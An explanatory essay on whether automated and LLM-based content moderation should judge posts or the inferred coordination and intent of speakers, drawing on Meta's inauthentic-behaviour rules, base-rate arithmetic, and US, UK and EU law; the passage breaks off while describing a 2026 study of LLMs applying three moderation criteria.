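# Should automated moderation judge speech, or the speaker's inferred coordination and intent?

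## The post, the account and the network as objects of moderation

Content moderation is how an online platform decides which posts and accounts to keep, restrict or remove. Platforms publish their rules, and software applies them to far more material than people could read.

Content-based enforcement acts against a post because of what it says or shows, such as a threat or a slur. Actor-based enforcement acts against an account or a network of accounts because of how it behaves, who seems to run it or what that person seems to intend, even if every post is harmless. Platforms have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for parts of both jobs. An LLM moderator receives a platform's rules together with a post or an account, and decides whether something broke the rules or recommends a decision. Whether it should judge the speech or the speaker depends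 on whom each approach wrongly punishes, whom it misses, whom it deters from speaking, and how easily someone can fake the evidence.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is convenient to study because it publishes its current rules and earlier versions of them.

### Actors, behavior and content

The usual vocabulary comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) by Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika. It sorts the elements of an online deception campaign into three categories. Manipulative actors (A) take part knowingly and hide their identity and intent; one of her examples is a military intelligence service running a fictitious hacker persona. Deceptive behavior (B) covers the techniques, from large numbers of automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Harmful content (C) is the message itself, such as hate speech or a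 false cure. A later proposal, published by Brookings, adds a D for distribution.

François observed that the American public argued mostly about actors, the technology industry worked on behavior, and governments tried to regulate content. In her explanation, governments focused on content because anyone can look at a post and form an opinion of it, while hardly anyone outside the platform can see patterns across accounts or trace who runs them. Outsiders can therefore often check the removal of a post against the rule, but they mostly have to trust the platform when it removes a network for its behavior.

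One of her examples shows the order in which evidence tends to arrive. On September 11, 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognized the content as a hoax. Evidence that the accounts had worked together to simulate a local panic emerged later. The platforms and the US government attributed the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg, only several years after that. A moderator that must act within minutes will usually have the post, perhaps some evidence of coordination, and little solid evidence about who runs the accounts.

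### From a removed post to a closed account

The mildest common penalty is the loss of the post. Meta may also add a strike to the account, and accumulated strikes lead to account-level penalties, which are restriction, suspension or deletion. Under Meta's published rules for Facebook, the first strike brings a warning, and strikes two to six bring limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating anything for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for thirty. After that, Meta disables the account. The Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's decisions, has pointed out that this contradicts Meta's *Disabling accounts*, which mentions 30-day restrictions after only five strikes.

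Meta's strike system penalizes accounts, but each strike comes from a post that broke a rule. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first ruling on a permanent ban, distinguishes this system from a "one and done" track for a single egregious violation. When users report an account, Meta's reviewers look at its profile picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. The Board upheld the ban, but it found "user behavior and recent activity", the factors Meta names for egregious cases, so open-ended that different reviewers could reach unjustifiably different results. It also objected that Meta has no penalty between letting strikes accumulate and imposing a permanent ban.

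Meta's *Account Integrity* lists "activity or behaviour indicative of a clear violating purpose" as a ground for restricting or disabling an account, separate from egregious and persistent violations. As written, the clause therefore does not seem to require that any post has broken a rule. Whoever applies it must use intent inference, which means estimating what a speaker is trying to achieve from text, history or behavior.

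A rule can use intent in two ways. It can require bad intent as well as a violating text before imposing a penalty, which protects the speaker. It can also allow a penalty for inferred intent when no text broke a rule, which exposes people whom a content rule would not penalize. The "violating purpose" clause seems to do the second. The same policy also lets Meta act against accounts that show "close linkage" with a violating network, which could include someone who has posted nothing objectionable.

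### Rules against networks

The central rule for networks covers coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), Meta's term for networks of fake accounts that adversaries use to deceive the company or its users. The term combines two ideas that are easily confused. Coordination means several accounts acting together, whether openly or secretly. Inauthenticity means deception about who runs an account or how many people are behind a message. Either can occur without the other, as when a choir sings together without deceiving anyone or one person uses a single invented identity.

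The 2019 wording in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defined CIB as the use of several accounts, Pages or Groups "working in concert" to mislead people, with fake accounts central to the operation. Gleicher, then Meta's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the reasoning that October in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. He wrote that most of what such campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if authentic people had posted it. A content rule would therefore leave most of it up. Meta instead acts on the behavior it sees, he wrote, regardless of who is behind it or what they say.

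That claim describes how Meta finds a violation better than how it sets the penalty. In the same post, Gleicher described penalties that depend a good deal on the actor. For a domestic campaign without government involvement, Meta would remove the accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, including real ones. If a foreign actor or a government was behind the campaign, Meta would remove everything connected to the operation and to the people and organizations behind it. Meta would permanently remove the entire presence of an organization that existed mainly to run manipulation campaigns. Finding a violation also depends partly on the actor, because establishing that an identity is false requires learning something about the person using it.

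Meta has since rewritten the rule several times. One later version required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but the current one does not. It defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. The list of forbidden deceptions no longer includes misleading people about the popularity of content. It now covers deception about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity behind the accounts. These changes move the test away from what operators want and toward whom they pretend to be, though the general definition still includes a goal of deceiving. The rule applies regardless of content or ideology, and Meta says it may leave up real communities that an operation has infiltrated. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat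 Report* (2026) repeats the principle, "we focus on behavior, not content", for foreign and domestic networks alike.

In 2021 Meta went further and introduced a policy against "coordinated social harm", in which networks of mainly authentic users organize to break its content rules systematically (Gleicher, 2021, *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*). The first case was a network around Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. Members of the network used real and duplicate accounts to post health misinformation, hate speech and incitement. Meta removed the network and blocked its web domains but did not ban all Querdenken content. The posts themselves broke Meta's rules, and because the members had coordinated, Meta extended the penalty from the posts to the core of the group.

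Three months later, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) added two more grounds. Brigading is working together to harass or silence others by mass-commenting or mass-posting. Mass reporting is working together to file complaints so that Meta wrongly removes someone. The first network removed for mass reporting, in Vietnam, had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. Neither definition requires a fake account. The brigading definition also does not say that each comment must break a rule, so a brigade differs from a lively protest in the purpose of the people commenting.

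### How an LLM moderator reaches a decision

A team at Meta AI described the mechanics in December 2025. In the formulation of Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, the system first joins three pieces of text into one prompt: an instruction that sets the task, the policy, and the content under review. The model works through the policy step by step in writing. It then gives a label, violation or no violation, and the system reads off the probability p that the model attached to "violation". Finally it compares p with a threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1:

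flag the item if p ≥ τ

Engineers, not the model, set the threshold τ, using a validation set (a collection of examples with known answers) to meet an error target. A higher threshold means fewer wrong flags and more missed violations.

The model has usually stated its conclusion in its reasoning before it writes the label, so the probability p tends to bunch near 0 or 1, and moving the threshold changes few decisions. On one of three moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues could catch only 5% of violations when they required 90% of flags to be correct. The figure rose to 59% when the model gave a first decision, answered narrower questions about the evidence and then decided again. Averaging p over several separately generated chains of reasoning improved results on another task by three to five percentage points. A raw score of 0.98 from such a system should not be read as a 98% chance that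 the user broke a rule.

The formula includes a term for "content" but none for the speaker. The example prompt, however, contains the account's username, bio, stated country and follower count, as well as recent posts. Liu and colleagues also mention a profile-matching task in which the model compares two profile pictures, which does not involve judging speech. A platform can therefore run what it regards as a content classifier and still let the name or country affect p, and a user who sees only "your post violated our policy" cannot tell whether they did.

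Such systems already act on networks. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes experiments using more advanced AI for enforcement, with people writing the policies and evaluating the systems. By August, Meta had reported using language models to automate enforcement against a terrorist organization that had tried to rebuild its presence with about 9,000 accounts and other assets.

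### Forty objections to a data center

Suppose a company plans a data center outside a town. Within one hour, forty accounts post much the same objection, that the data center will strain the grid and raise electricity bills. This could have three explanations.

(a) A residents' association has sent its members a template, and forty of them have posted it.

(b) A contractor working for someone with an interest in the outcome has posted one text from forty fake accounts.

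(c) The same contractor has had a language model reword every text, so that no two read alike.

| | Content rule | Signal: matching text | Signal: forty posts in an hour | CIB rule, if Meta knew the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Residents, shared template | No violation | Flags them | Flags them | Does not apply |
| (b) Contractor, copied text | No violation | Flags them | Flags them | Applies |
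| (c) Contractor, reworded text | No violation | Misses them | Flags them | Applies |

Opposing a building project breaks no content rule, so content-based enforcement leaves all the posts up. This is fair to the residents but does nothing to stop the contractor. Text matching cannot distinguish the residents' posts from the contractor's copies, and once the contractor pays to have the copies reworded, it catches only the residents. Timing analysis flags everyone until the contractor spreads his posts over a week, which he can easily do. The residents post right after a meeting and have no reason to space theirs out.

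The sign-up dates, devices, network addresses and payments behind the accounts do separate the cases, but they can also mislead. Residents who post from the village hall share one internet connection, while an Iranian network in Meta's 2026 report used proxy addresses and clean devices to avoid any such overlap. Coordination detectors weigh many of these signals together, with mixed results.

The reworded version now occurs in practice. Meta found some form of generative AI in every CIB network it described in that report. In an operation run from Israel, clusters of automated accounts used a commercial AI service to write comments fitted to each post. Meta says it still caught the networks through behavioral and technical signals, but this is evidence only about those networks, since the report can't include any that Meta missed.

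In late August 2026, X announced that it had found some 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, about 200 of which had posted against American data centers. X named no accounts. The Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) notes that X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centers for his AI businesses, and cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. With opposition this common, a post against data centers is almost no evidence of whether the account behind it is genuine.

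### Counting the errors

Four measures help describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of violations that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent posts or accounts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. The base rate is the share of violations among everything it examines, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

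A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are covert, meaning that someone secretly runs them as part of a campaign. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- It catches 900 covert accounts and misses 100.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 accounts, which is 9,990.
- It flags 10,890 accounts in all, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.

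The detector classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but it flags eleven innocent accounts for every covert one it catches. Because only one account in a thousand is covert, a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly. For nine in ten flags to be correct, with the same share of covert accounts caught, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

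The detector's precision depends heavily on how common the accounts it looks for are. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts of every kind made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the same detector would reach a precision of about 83%. Covert political networks are far rarer. One that Meta removed before the Hungarian election had six Facebook accounts and four Pages, and the Israeli one had about 1,260 accounts, on services with billions of users. If ten accounts in a million were covert, the detector would find nine of them and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 others.

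If engineers tune the threshold τ on a validation set in which half the examples are violations, the same recall and false-positive rate give 99% precision. That figure does not predict precision on live traffic in which one account in a thousand is covert.

Investigators avoid this problem by searching only accounts tied to a known fake. Gleicher reported that the inquiry behind a Chinese network Meta removed in late 2021 began with press coverage of a single fake account and ended with 595 Facebook accounts. Among accounts with such ties, the base rate may be one in two instead of one in a thousand, and a mediocre detector then works well. But this first step also determines who comes under suspicion. If the contractor's accounts join the residents' Facebook group and post in the same hour, all forty residents become suspects.

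## Arguments and legal tests on intent, deception and association

If Meta suspended the forty residents after the contractor's accounts joined their group, it would be punishing people whose posts had nothing wrong with them. People who want moderation to judge only speech object to penalties that speakers cannot trace to anything they said. Those who want it to judge speakers and networks are thinking of the contractor, whose posts are just as harmless but are attributed to forty townspeople who do not exist.

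### Reasons to judge the speech

The author of a removed post can contest the decision because anyone can check her words against the rule. She can explain that she was quoting someone, and a court or the Oversight Board can examine the same words the platform did. A resident suspended for coordination would find it much harder to contest the decision, because she would need to see the sign-up dates, devices and network addresses behind it. Meta has a fair reason to withhold them, since the contractor could also use them to learn what to change.

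But the words alone often don't settle their meaning. The UK government's *Fact sheet on changes to the illegal content duties* defended a new clause on context on the grounds that providers will often find content hard to judge without context. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ToxicBERT, an older automated classifier, which labeled "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" a threat. The rest of the conversation, which the participants can also see, would have helped. So the example is a reason to read more text, but not obviously to collect device records.

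A content rule also applies to everyone alike. A rule that judges the speaker requires somebody to decide which facts about the speaker count, and the results can be ugly. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which the British communications regulator writes for platforms, includes a scoring sheet for advertisements for sexual services. Academics developed the sheet, which has 26 indicators, to help police find people being controlled for profit. If an advertisement scores 30 of a possible 44 points, a platform can reasonably infer that it is illegal unless there is evidence to the contrary. Text that resembles other advertisements scores three points, a "high risk nationality" three and poor grammar one. A woman from a country at war therefore starts three points closer to removal than a British woman who posts the same advertisement. Ofcom warns that independent sex workers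 may show the same signs, for instance because English is not their first language. It uses the sheet anyway because platforms can hardly tell independent workers' advertisements from those of people being controlled by the text alone.

Intent is harder to observe than nationality. Wang and colleagues point out that most platform policies make abuse depend on the speaker's state of mind, which the detection methods they surveyed, published up to early 2024, could not reliably infer from a short text. Courts can't observe intent either, so they infer it from conduct, for example by treating a signature as evidence that someone meant to enter a contract. If a contractor buys forty phone numbers to register forty accounts, that is better evidence of his purpose than anything in his posts. The difficulty of observing intent is therefore a strong objection to inferring it from one post, but a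 much weaker objection to inferring it from conduct.

The last argument on this side concerns anonymity and association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organization to hand over its membership lists, because exposure would bring reprisals and keep people from joining. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Both rulings restrain governments, not private platforms, but their reasoning applies to platforms to some extent. If a resident can lose her account for belonging to the same group as a fake account, she has a reason to stay out of groups.

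The usual answer is that a pseudonym only withholds a name, while forty invented residents also mislead a town council about how many people object. This seems right about the contractor, but the distinction is not always clear. Margaret McIntyre signed some of her leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had acted almost alone. The answer also doesn't justify penalties for mere linkage, such as those Meta's account rules allow, because a person can have links to a deceptive network without deceiving anyone.

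### Reasons to judge the speaker or the network

As Gleicher noted, most of what influence campaigns post would be acceptable from honest people, and sometimes honest people post the same material. According to the Columbia Journalism Review newsletter *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), Facebook (now Meta) said in a 2021 threat report that it had seen deceptive campaigns reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and real people share memes without knowing that an operation had made them. A content rule strict enough to remove such a campaign would also remove those people's posts.

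If every post would be fine from someone else, the harm must come from what readers conclude from the source and number of the posts. An argument about electricity bills is good or bad whoever makes it, but forty worried neighbors making it are evidence about the town in a way that one paid contractor isn't. The harm therefore depends on somebody seeing the posts. The suspected Chinese accounts that Linvill traced on X had no engagement, so they deceived hardly anyone, yet a rule against deception treats them the same as accounts with a million readers.

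A rule against deception lets a platform avoid choosing between viewpoints. Kalenský, in *What more could we want from social media platforms*, notes that companies that target a campaign's deceptive methods can reject the charge that they act as a "Ministry of Truth", but he also thinks the approach has clear weaknesses. One appears in a leaked internal report on Stop the Steal, the campaign against the 2020 US election result. According to CJR, Facebook staff concluded that the emphasis on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. In a 2025 critique of Meta's announcements, summarized by Giglietto in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Hurcombe argues that the concept of coordinated inauthentic behavior moves responsibility outside the company and draws attention away from hyperpartisan verified accounts. A viewpoint-neutral rule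 may also be applied selectively, since investigators choose which networks to examine and outsiders can rarely see the ones they passed over.

The same words can mean different things in different settings. "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" is something a parent might tell a teenager. Billy Counterman sent it to Coles Whalen, a musician who had never answered him, as one of hundreds of Facebook messages over two years. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. At the Supreme Court hearing in his case, Chief Justice Roberts read the sentence aloud and joked that he couldn't promise he had never said it. No classifier that sees only the sentence could get both uses right. The difference lies in the record of conduct between two people, which Whalen had in her inbox, so the example does not show that a platform needs to know Counterman's politics or his associates.

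The contractor can now easily generate forty different posts by machine instead of copying one, which strengthens the case for looking past the wording. But honest people use the same tools. A resident who asks a chatbot to polish her objection will sound like the contractor's accounts, and if her neighbors do the same, their posts will resemble one another without any plan. Wording therefore no longer indicates whether posters are acting independently or conspiring. An LLM moderator that reads only posts will be a poor judge of who is behind them, whatever its skill with language. Account records may be better evidence, at least until they become as easy to fake.

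### What "coordinated" and "inauthentic" mean

The case for judging networks assumes that a platform can identify which ones are coordinated and inauthentic. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, by François and douek, traces this vocabulary to policies that platforms wrote under intense pressure after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, to cover a gap that trolls had exposed.

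The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that drawing the line is a value judgment that "actors of all stripes" will exploit. She wrote that "rare is the piece of online content that is truly authentic" because nearly everybody tries to please the algorithm a little.

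The same difficulty soon arose in the United States. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative group, after the *Washington Post* reported that it was behind a large number of replies casting doubt on the election and playing down Covid-19. The communication researcher Shannon McGregor discussed the case in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (2020), objecting that enlisting supporters in coordinated efforts online is "a routine campaign practice" (quoted in CJR).

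Facebook's definition of CIB required the use of fake accounts to mislead people. The company said many deceptive efforts fell short of that, such as using political topics to lure readers to pages full of advertisements. In the Turning Point case, Facebook said a marketing firm had recruited teenagers to "pose as unaffiliated voters". On this view, the problem was that the teenagers hid their affiliation, not that they posted from a script.

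This answer has merit because it replaces a question of degree (how coordinated is too coordinated?) with one that usually has a yes or no answer (does the person on the profile exist and run the account?). But it has two weaknesses. First, if the contractor pays forty real townspeople to post objections under their own names, readers are misled about as badly as before, even though no account is fake. Second, the answer covers only CIB. Meta's later rules on brigading, mass reporting and networks of authentic users don't require fake accounts, so McGregor's objection applies fully to them.

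Outside Meta, the meaning of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) has changed. The Integrity Institute, an organization for people who work on platform safety, includes collaboration between real users when they exploit a platform's mechanisms for purposes "the platform doesn't feel are legitimate". Forty residents using a template could fall under that definition if the platform disliked template campaigns. The glossary of InterAction, an alliance of aid organizations, extends CIB to groups that promote hateful or dangerous content, although the concept was meant to exclude content. According to Giglietto's summary, a 2025 paper by Thiele proposes dropping inauthenticity because it confuses deception, which merely looks suspect, with manipulation, which is the real problem. Manipulation may be what matters morally, but it is harder to establish than a false profile, and Meta has removed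 similar wording from its own definition.

The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms’ Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) compared 154 policies on thirteen platforms and found that they targeted behavior most often, with content close behind. It describes a trade-off familiar to lawyers, in which precise rules are more predictable than flexible standards but leave more loopholes. Facebook had cited a specific policy for 94% of its major takedowns, but it had also changed 21 of its 27 policies at least once in about five months, which made its rules harder to predict. The trade-off is sharper for an LLM moderator than for a small team of investigators. If its instructions say "inauthentic" without the fake-account test, it will apply the sense of the word it learned in training to every account it reviews.

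### Intent as a condition and intent as a substitute

Many quarrels about intent are really about where it sits in the rule. Let V mean that the text violates a content rule, and I that the moderator infers bad intent. There are then three possible rules:

- content alone: penalize if V
- intent as an added condition: penalize if V and I
- intent as a substitute: penalize if V or I

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 contain threatening words. Sixty of those are meant as threats, and forty are jokes or quotations. The people who wrote the other 9,900 posts mean no harm. A model correctly infers bad intent for 90% of the people who have it and wrongly infers it for 10% of those who don't.

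| Rule | Penalized | Of these, without bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 40 |
| V and I | 58 | 4 |
| V or I | 1,090 | 1,030 |

With the same error rates, the same model prevents 36 jokers from being penalized when inferred intent is added as a condition to the content rule, but penalizes 990 additional innocent people when inferred intent replaces that rule. The added condition also leaves six real threats up. However badly the model judges people, an added condition can never penalize anyone the content rule would not have penalized, whereas a substitute can.

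Platform policies use intent both to protect speakers and to condemn them. Instagram's guidelines, as Wang and colleagues quote them, allowed users to share hate speech in order to challenge it, but asked them to "express your intent clearly". TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does" attack people for protected attributes. Read literally, that includes content intended as an attack even if its words attack nobody.

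The strength of some arguments depends on whether inferred intent is added to the requirement of a violating text or substituted for it. "The law considers intent, so moderators should infer it" is a sound argument for the added condition, but it does not justify penalizing people whose posts break no rule. "Nobody can read intent from a post" is a nearly decisive objection to the substitute. Against the added condition, it shows only that the outcome depends on the default. If the moderator presumes bad intent until the user disproves it, the condition protects almost nobody, and the rule is effectively V again.

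Opposing a data center violates no content rule. If a moderation system must find a content violation before it considers intent, it never examines anyone's intent here, and both the residents and the contractor are safe. If intent can substitute for a content violation, the residents' safety depends on how a model describes their purpose. Both they and the contractor want to change a council's decision by showing up in numbers, so intent in this sense doesn't distinguish them, but the contractor's creation of forty fake people does.

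The rule against CIB therefore replaces the violating text with another act that someone can check, the false identity, and adds a goal of deceiving. Its critics sometimes treat it as substituting intent alone. The residents have much more to fear from Meta's "clear violating purpose" clause, which specifies no such act. A platform could also require people to disclose that somebody paid for their posts. Failing to disclose is an act too, so the platform could reach the contractor who pays real townspeople without guessing at anyone's motives.

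### Threats and recklessness in US law

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) gives a clear official explanation of why a legal system might add an intent condition. Colorado had convicted Counterman of stalking Whalen, who had stopped walking alone and canceled performances out of fear, and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two because the state courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would regard his messages as threats (Howe, *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*).

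The Court's test has two steps. Whether a statement is a threat still depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. The state must then also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, justified the second step by its effect on other speakers. People may hold back lawful speech because they fear that they or the legal system will misjudge it, or because they can't afford the legal costs even if they win. To protect such speech, the Court accepted that some real threats will go unpunished because the state can't prove the speaker's state of mind. It chose recklessness over a stricter standard, which would have required proof that the speaker knew or wanted his words to threaten, as a compromise between protecting speech and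 protecting victims.

Justice Barrett dissented, arguing that a threat does the same injury whatever the speaker intended. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought recklessness was too low a bar for threats in general. Her point that Colorado had prosecuted a pattern of contact matters more here than the holding. She reasoned that when a man keeps writing to a woman who has blocked him, the content of the messages can be irrelevant, and punishing him poses little danger to public debate. A platform can ban opening new accounts to reach someone who has blocked you, and it can enforce that rule without interpreting the messages or the sender's state of mind.

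*Counterman* binds American governments but not Meta or X, which may remove a threat without asking what its author was thinking. Platforms can still use its reasoning about how fear of error deters lawful speech, but that reasoning supports intent only as an added condition for penalizing a harmful text, not as a reason to penalize a harmless one for its suspected purpose.

### Inferring a state of mind under UK law

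Section 192 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to consider mental states when deciding whether content is illegal. A provider must use all relevant information reasonably available to it. It must treat the content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. What counts as reasonably available depends partly on the provider's size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgment.

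Intent is an added condition here as well. The OSA Network's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, a commentary by a civil society group, stresses that the offence under the Act is certain conduct linked to the content, not the content alone. But the standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to infer", is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed in *Counterman*, though the consequence is the loss of a post rather than prison. Ofcom concedes that in some cases a provider will probably never reach a firm conclusion about what a poster was thinking, but it still asks for a reasonable inference.

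Ofcom's guidance, whose third version dates from 25 June 2026, shows how much the inference of intent varies. When friends are joking or being sarcastic, context can rebut a claim that their language is threatening. For extreme pornography, the provider may assume the necessary state of mind from the posting itself, and a joke is no excuse. In intermediate cases, intent "may be inferred" from posting if the words are clear on their face, unless satire or fiction is plausible. When someone reshares a post, the provider must judge the resharer's state of mind, not the original author's. A journalist and a recruiter who share the same terrorist video may therefore be judged differently.

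Under the guidance, providers should also process only as much personal data as the judgment needs. For a post that may encourage self-harm, that means reading only enough of the preceding messages to show what kind of thread it is. A third party's suspicion is not enough by itself, so repeated accusations alone should not get someone punished. Providers should also consider that a user's report may be malicious, especially when it concerns a popular account or a commercial rival.

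For bots, section 192 applies the mental-state test to the person who controls the software or, if the provider doesn't know who that is, to the person who "may be assumed" to control it. This works well for a program that repeats its owner's text. But a bot that runs on a language model writes sentences its owner may never have seen, so the provider has to consider what the owner intended, or recklessly risked, when starting it.

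The offence closest to influence operations is foreign interference, which has three conditions. The person must engage in prohibited conduct, which online will most likely be misrepresentation, including of their identity or purpose, even if the information is true. They must act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. They must also intend to interfere with something such as political participation in the UK, or be reckless about doing so. If a foreign state paid the contractor and the town were British, his forty accurate posts about electricity bills might well be illegal. They would not be illegal under this offence if his client were domestic.

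Ofcom calls the foreign-power condition by far the hardest to infer and gives no examples of illegal posts. It mentions simultaneous mass posting of the same content as a signal of foreign interference tactics, but residents using a template do this too. It tells providers to make such decisions at a senior level and to weigh freedom of expression, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them to an LLM moderator.

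A provider need not judge illegality if its own terms already ban more than the law does and it applies them properly. A platform that wants to avoid inferring intent can therefore remove every threatening sentence, including jokes. The Act's intent condition then protects nobody on that platform, and Ofcom can only encourage providers to consider the downsides of such choices for their users.

### Reasons, appeals and suspensions under EU law

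The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) focuses more on how platforms must treat the people they penalize than on what platforms may prohibit. Most of its obligations have applied since February 2024. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a planned overhaul of EU data law that would also repeal an older regulation on platforms and their business users, partly because the DSA has made that regulation redundant.

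Article 14 requires providers to explain in their terms how they moderate, including any algorithmic decision-making, and to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. It does not forbid them to judge speakers, but it makes a clause like "clear violating purpose" awkward to defend, because users can hardly tell in advance what the clause covers.

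Article 17, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automated means, in enough detail for the user to contest the decision. A suspended resident who got such a statement would learn that the problem was the timing of her post or her membership of a group. The duty does not apply if the platform has no contact details for the user, or to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a user whose account is mistaken for a spam bot may get no explanation.

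The duty to give reasons arises when the platform acts on the ground that "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks its terms. A false name on a profile is plainly such information, but a shared device or a suspicious pattern of log-ins arguably isn't. On a literal reading, a platform that suspends people on such evidence could deny that it owes them reasons. The right of appeal in Article 20 begins with the same words, but the article also requires platforms to reverse a decision when a complaint shows that the user's "conduct does not warrant the measure taken", which suggests that the drafters had behavior in mind too.

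Article 23, on misuse, explicitly mentions intention. Platforms must suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and must likewise stop processing notices from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. In deciding, they weigh the proportion and gravity of the misuse and, "where it is possible to identify it", the user's intention, according to Prighter's *Article 23*, a compliance firm's copy of the provision. Intent thus helps determine whether to suspend someone and for how long, after the illegal posts or unfounded notices have occurred. A platform must describe its misuse policy in its terms and give examples of the facts it considers.

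A model may make the original decision alone, and automation is limited only on appeal. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months, and Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not leave to automated means alone. The article does not say how much the staff must do, so it is unclear whether an employee who glances at a model's draft answer and approves it satisfies the requirement. Small companies are exempt. A user who loses can go to court or to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. These remedies depend on the user complaining and having evidence, which for a removed post is the post itself but for a suspended network may have to be proof that forty people with similar opinions exist.

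## Tests of language models reading intent from posts

An LLM moderator that sees only a post has to infer the writer's intent from the wording. Researchers have tested this mainly on hate speech, threats and dangerous instructions, usually by comparing the model's reading with that of annotators, people who label examples for research. None of the researchers asked the people who wrote the posts what they had meant, which limits every result below.

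### What detectors could learn about intent

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review by Wang and colleagues, compared platform policies with the datasets researchers had used to train detectors. It covered 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive posts. Twenty mentioned intent in their instructions to annotators, and 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details of the user's profile. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target of the abuse.

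In most of these datasets, annotators saw each post in isolation and recorded an impression, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". A detector trained on those labels learns to reproduce the annotators' impressions. It can't learn to tell a threat from a joke if the annotators had no way to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues also checked 168 papers on detectors, published between 2013 and early 2024, for ten kinds of evidence beyond the basic text. Sixteen papers used information about the user, and only two used the platform's own rules. Wang and colleagues say intent is hard to detect mainly because people seldom state it, so a reader needs to know the conversation, the relationship between the people involved or a group's code words. But more context does not always improve labels, because annotators with different backgrounds may interpret it differently and agree less.

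The review also tested GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, on several statements with and without context, and the context changed its judgments. Four older detectors gave inconsistent answers to the same statements and relied heavily on single words. The test was only an illustration with a handful of sentences. The review covers published research, not the systems inside Meta or TikTok, and it stops before the current generation of language models. Those models follow written rules much better than the older detectors, so they might also be better at applying a rule about intent.

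### One post under three rules

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this directly. Most moderation benchmarks (standard test sets) use a single label, "unsafe", for posts that are unsafe for quite different reasons. A model can therefore score well without following any particular rule. The study separated three:

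- Appearance: a text is unsafe if offensive or sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. A passing swear word is allowed.
- Intention: a text is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behavior, or presses others into it. Quoting, reporting and criticizing are allowed.
- Demonstration: a text is unsafe if it gives practical guidance for causing harm. Merely asking for guidance is allowed.

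"I want to hurt him" breaks the intention rule but not the demonstration rule. Neutral instructions for committing fraud break the demonstration rule but not the intention rule.

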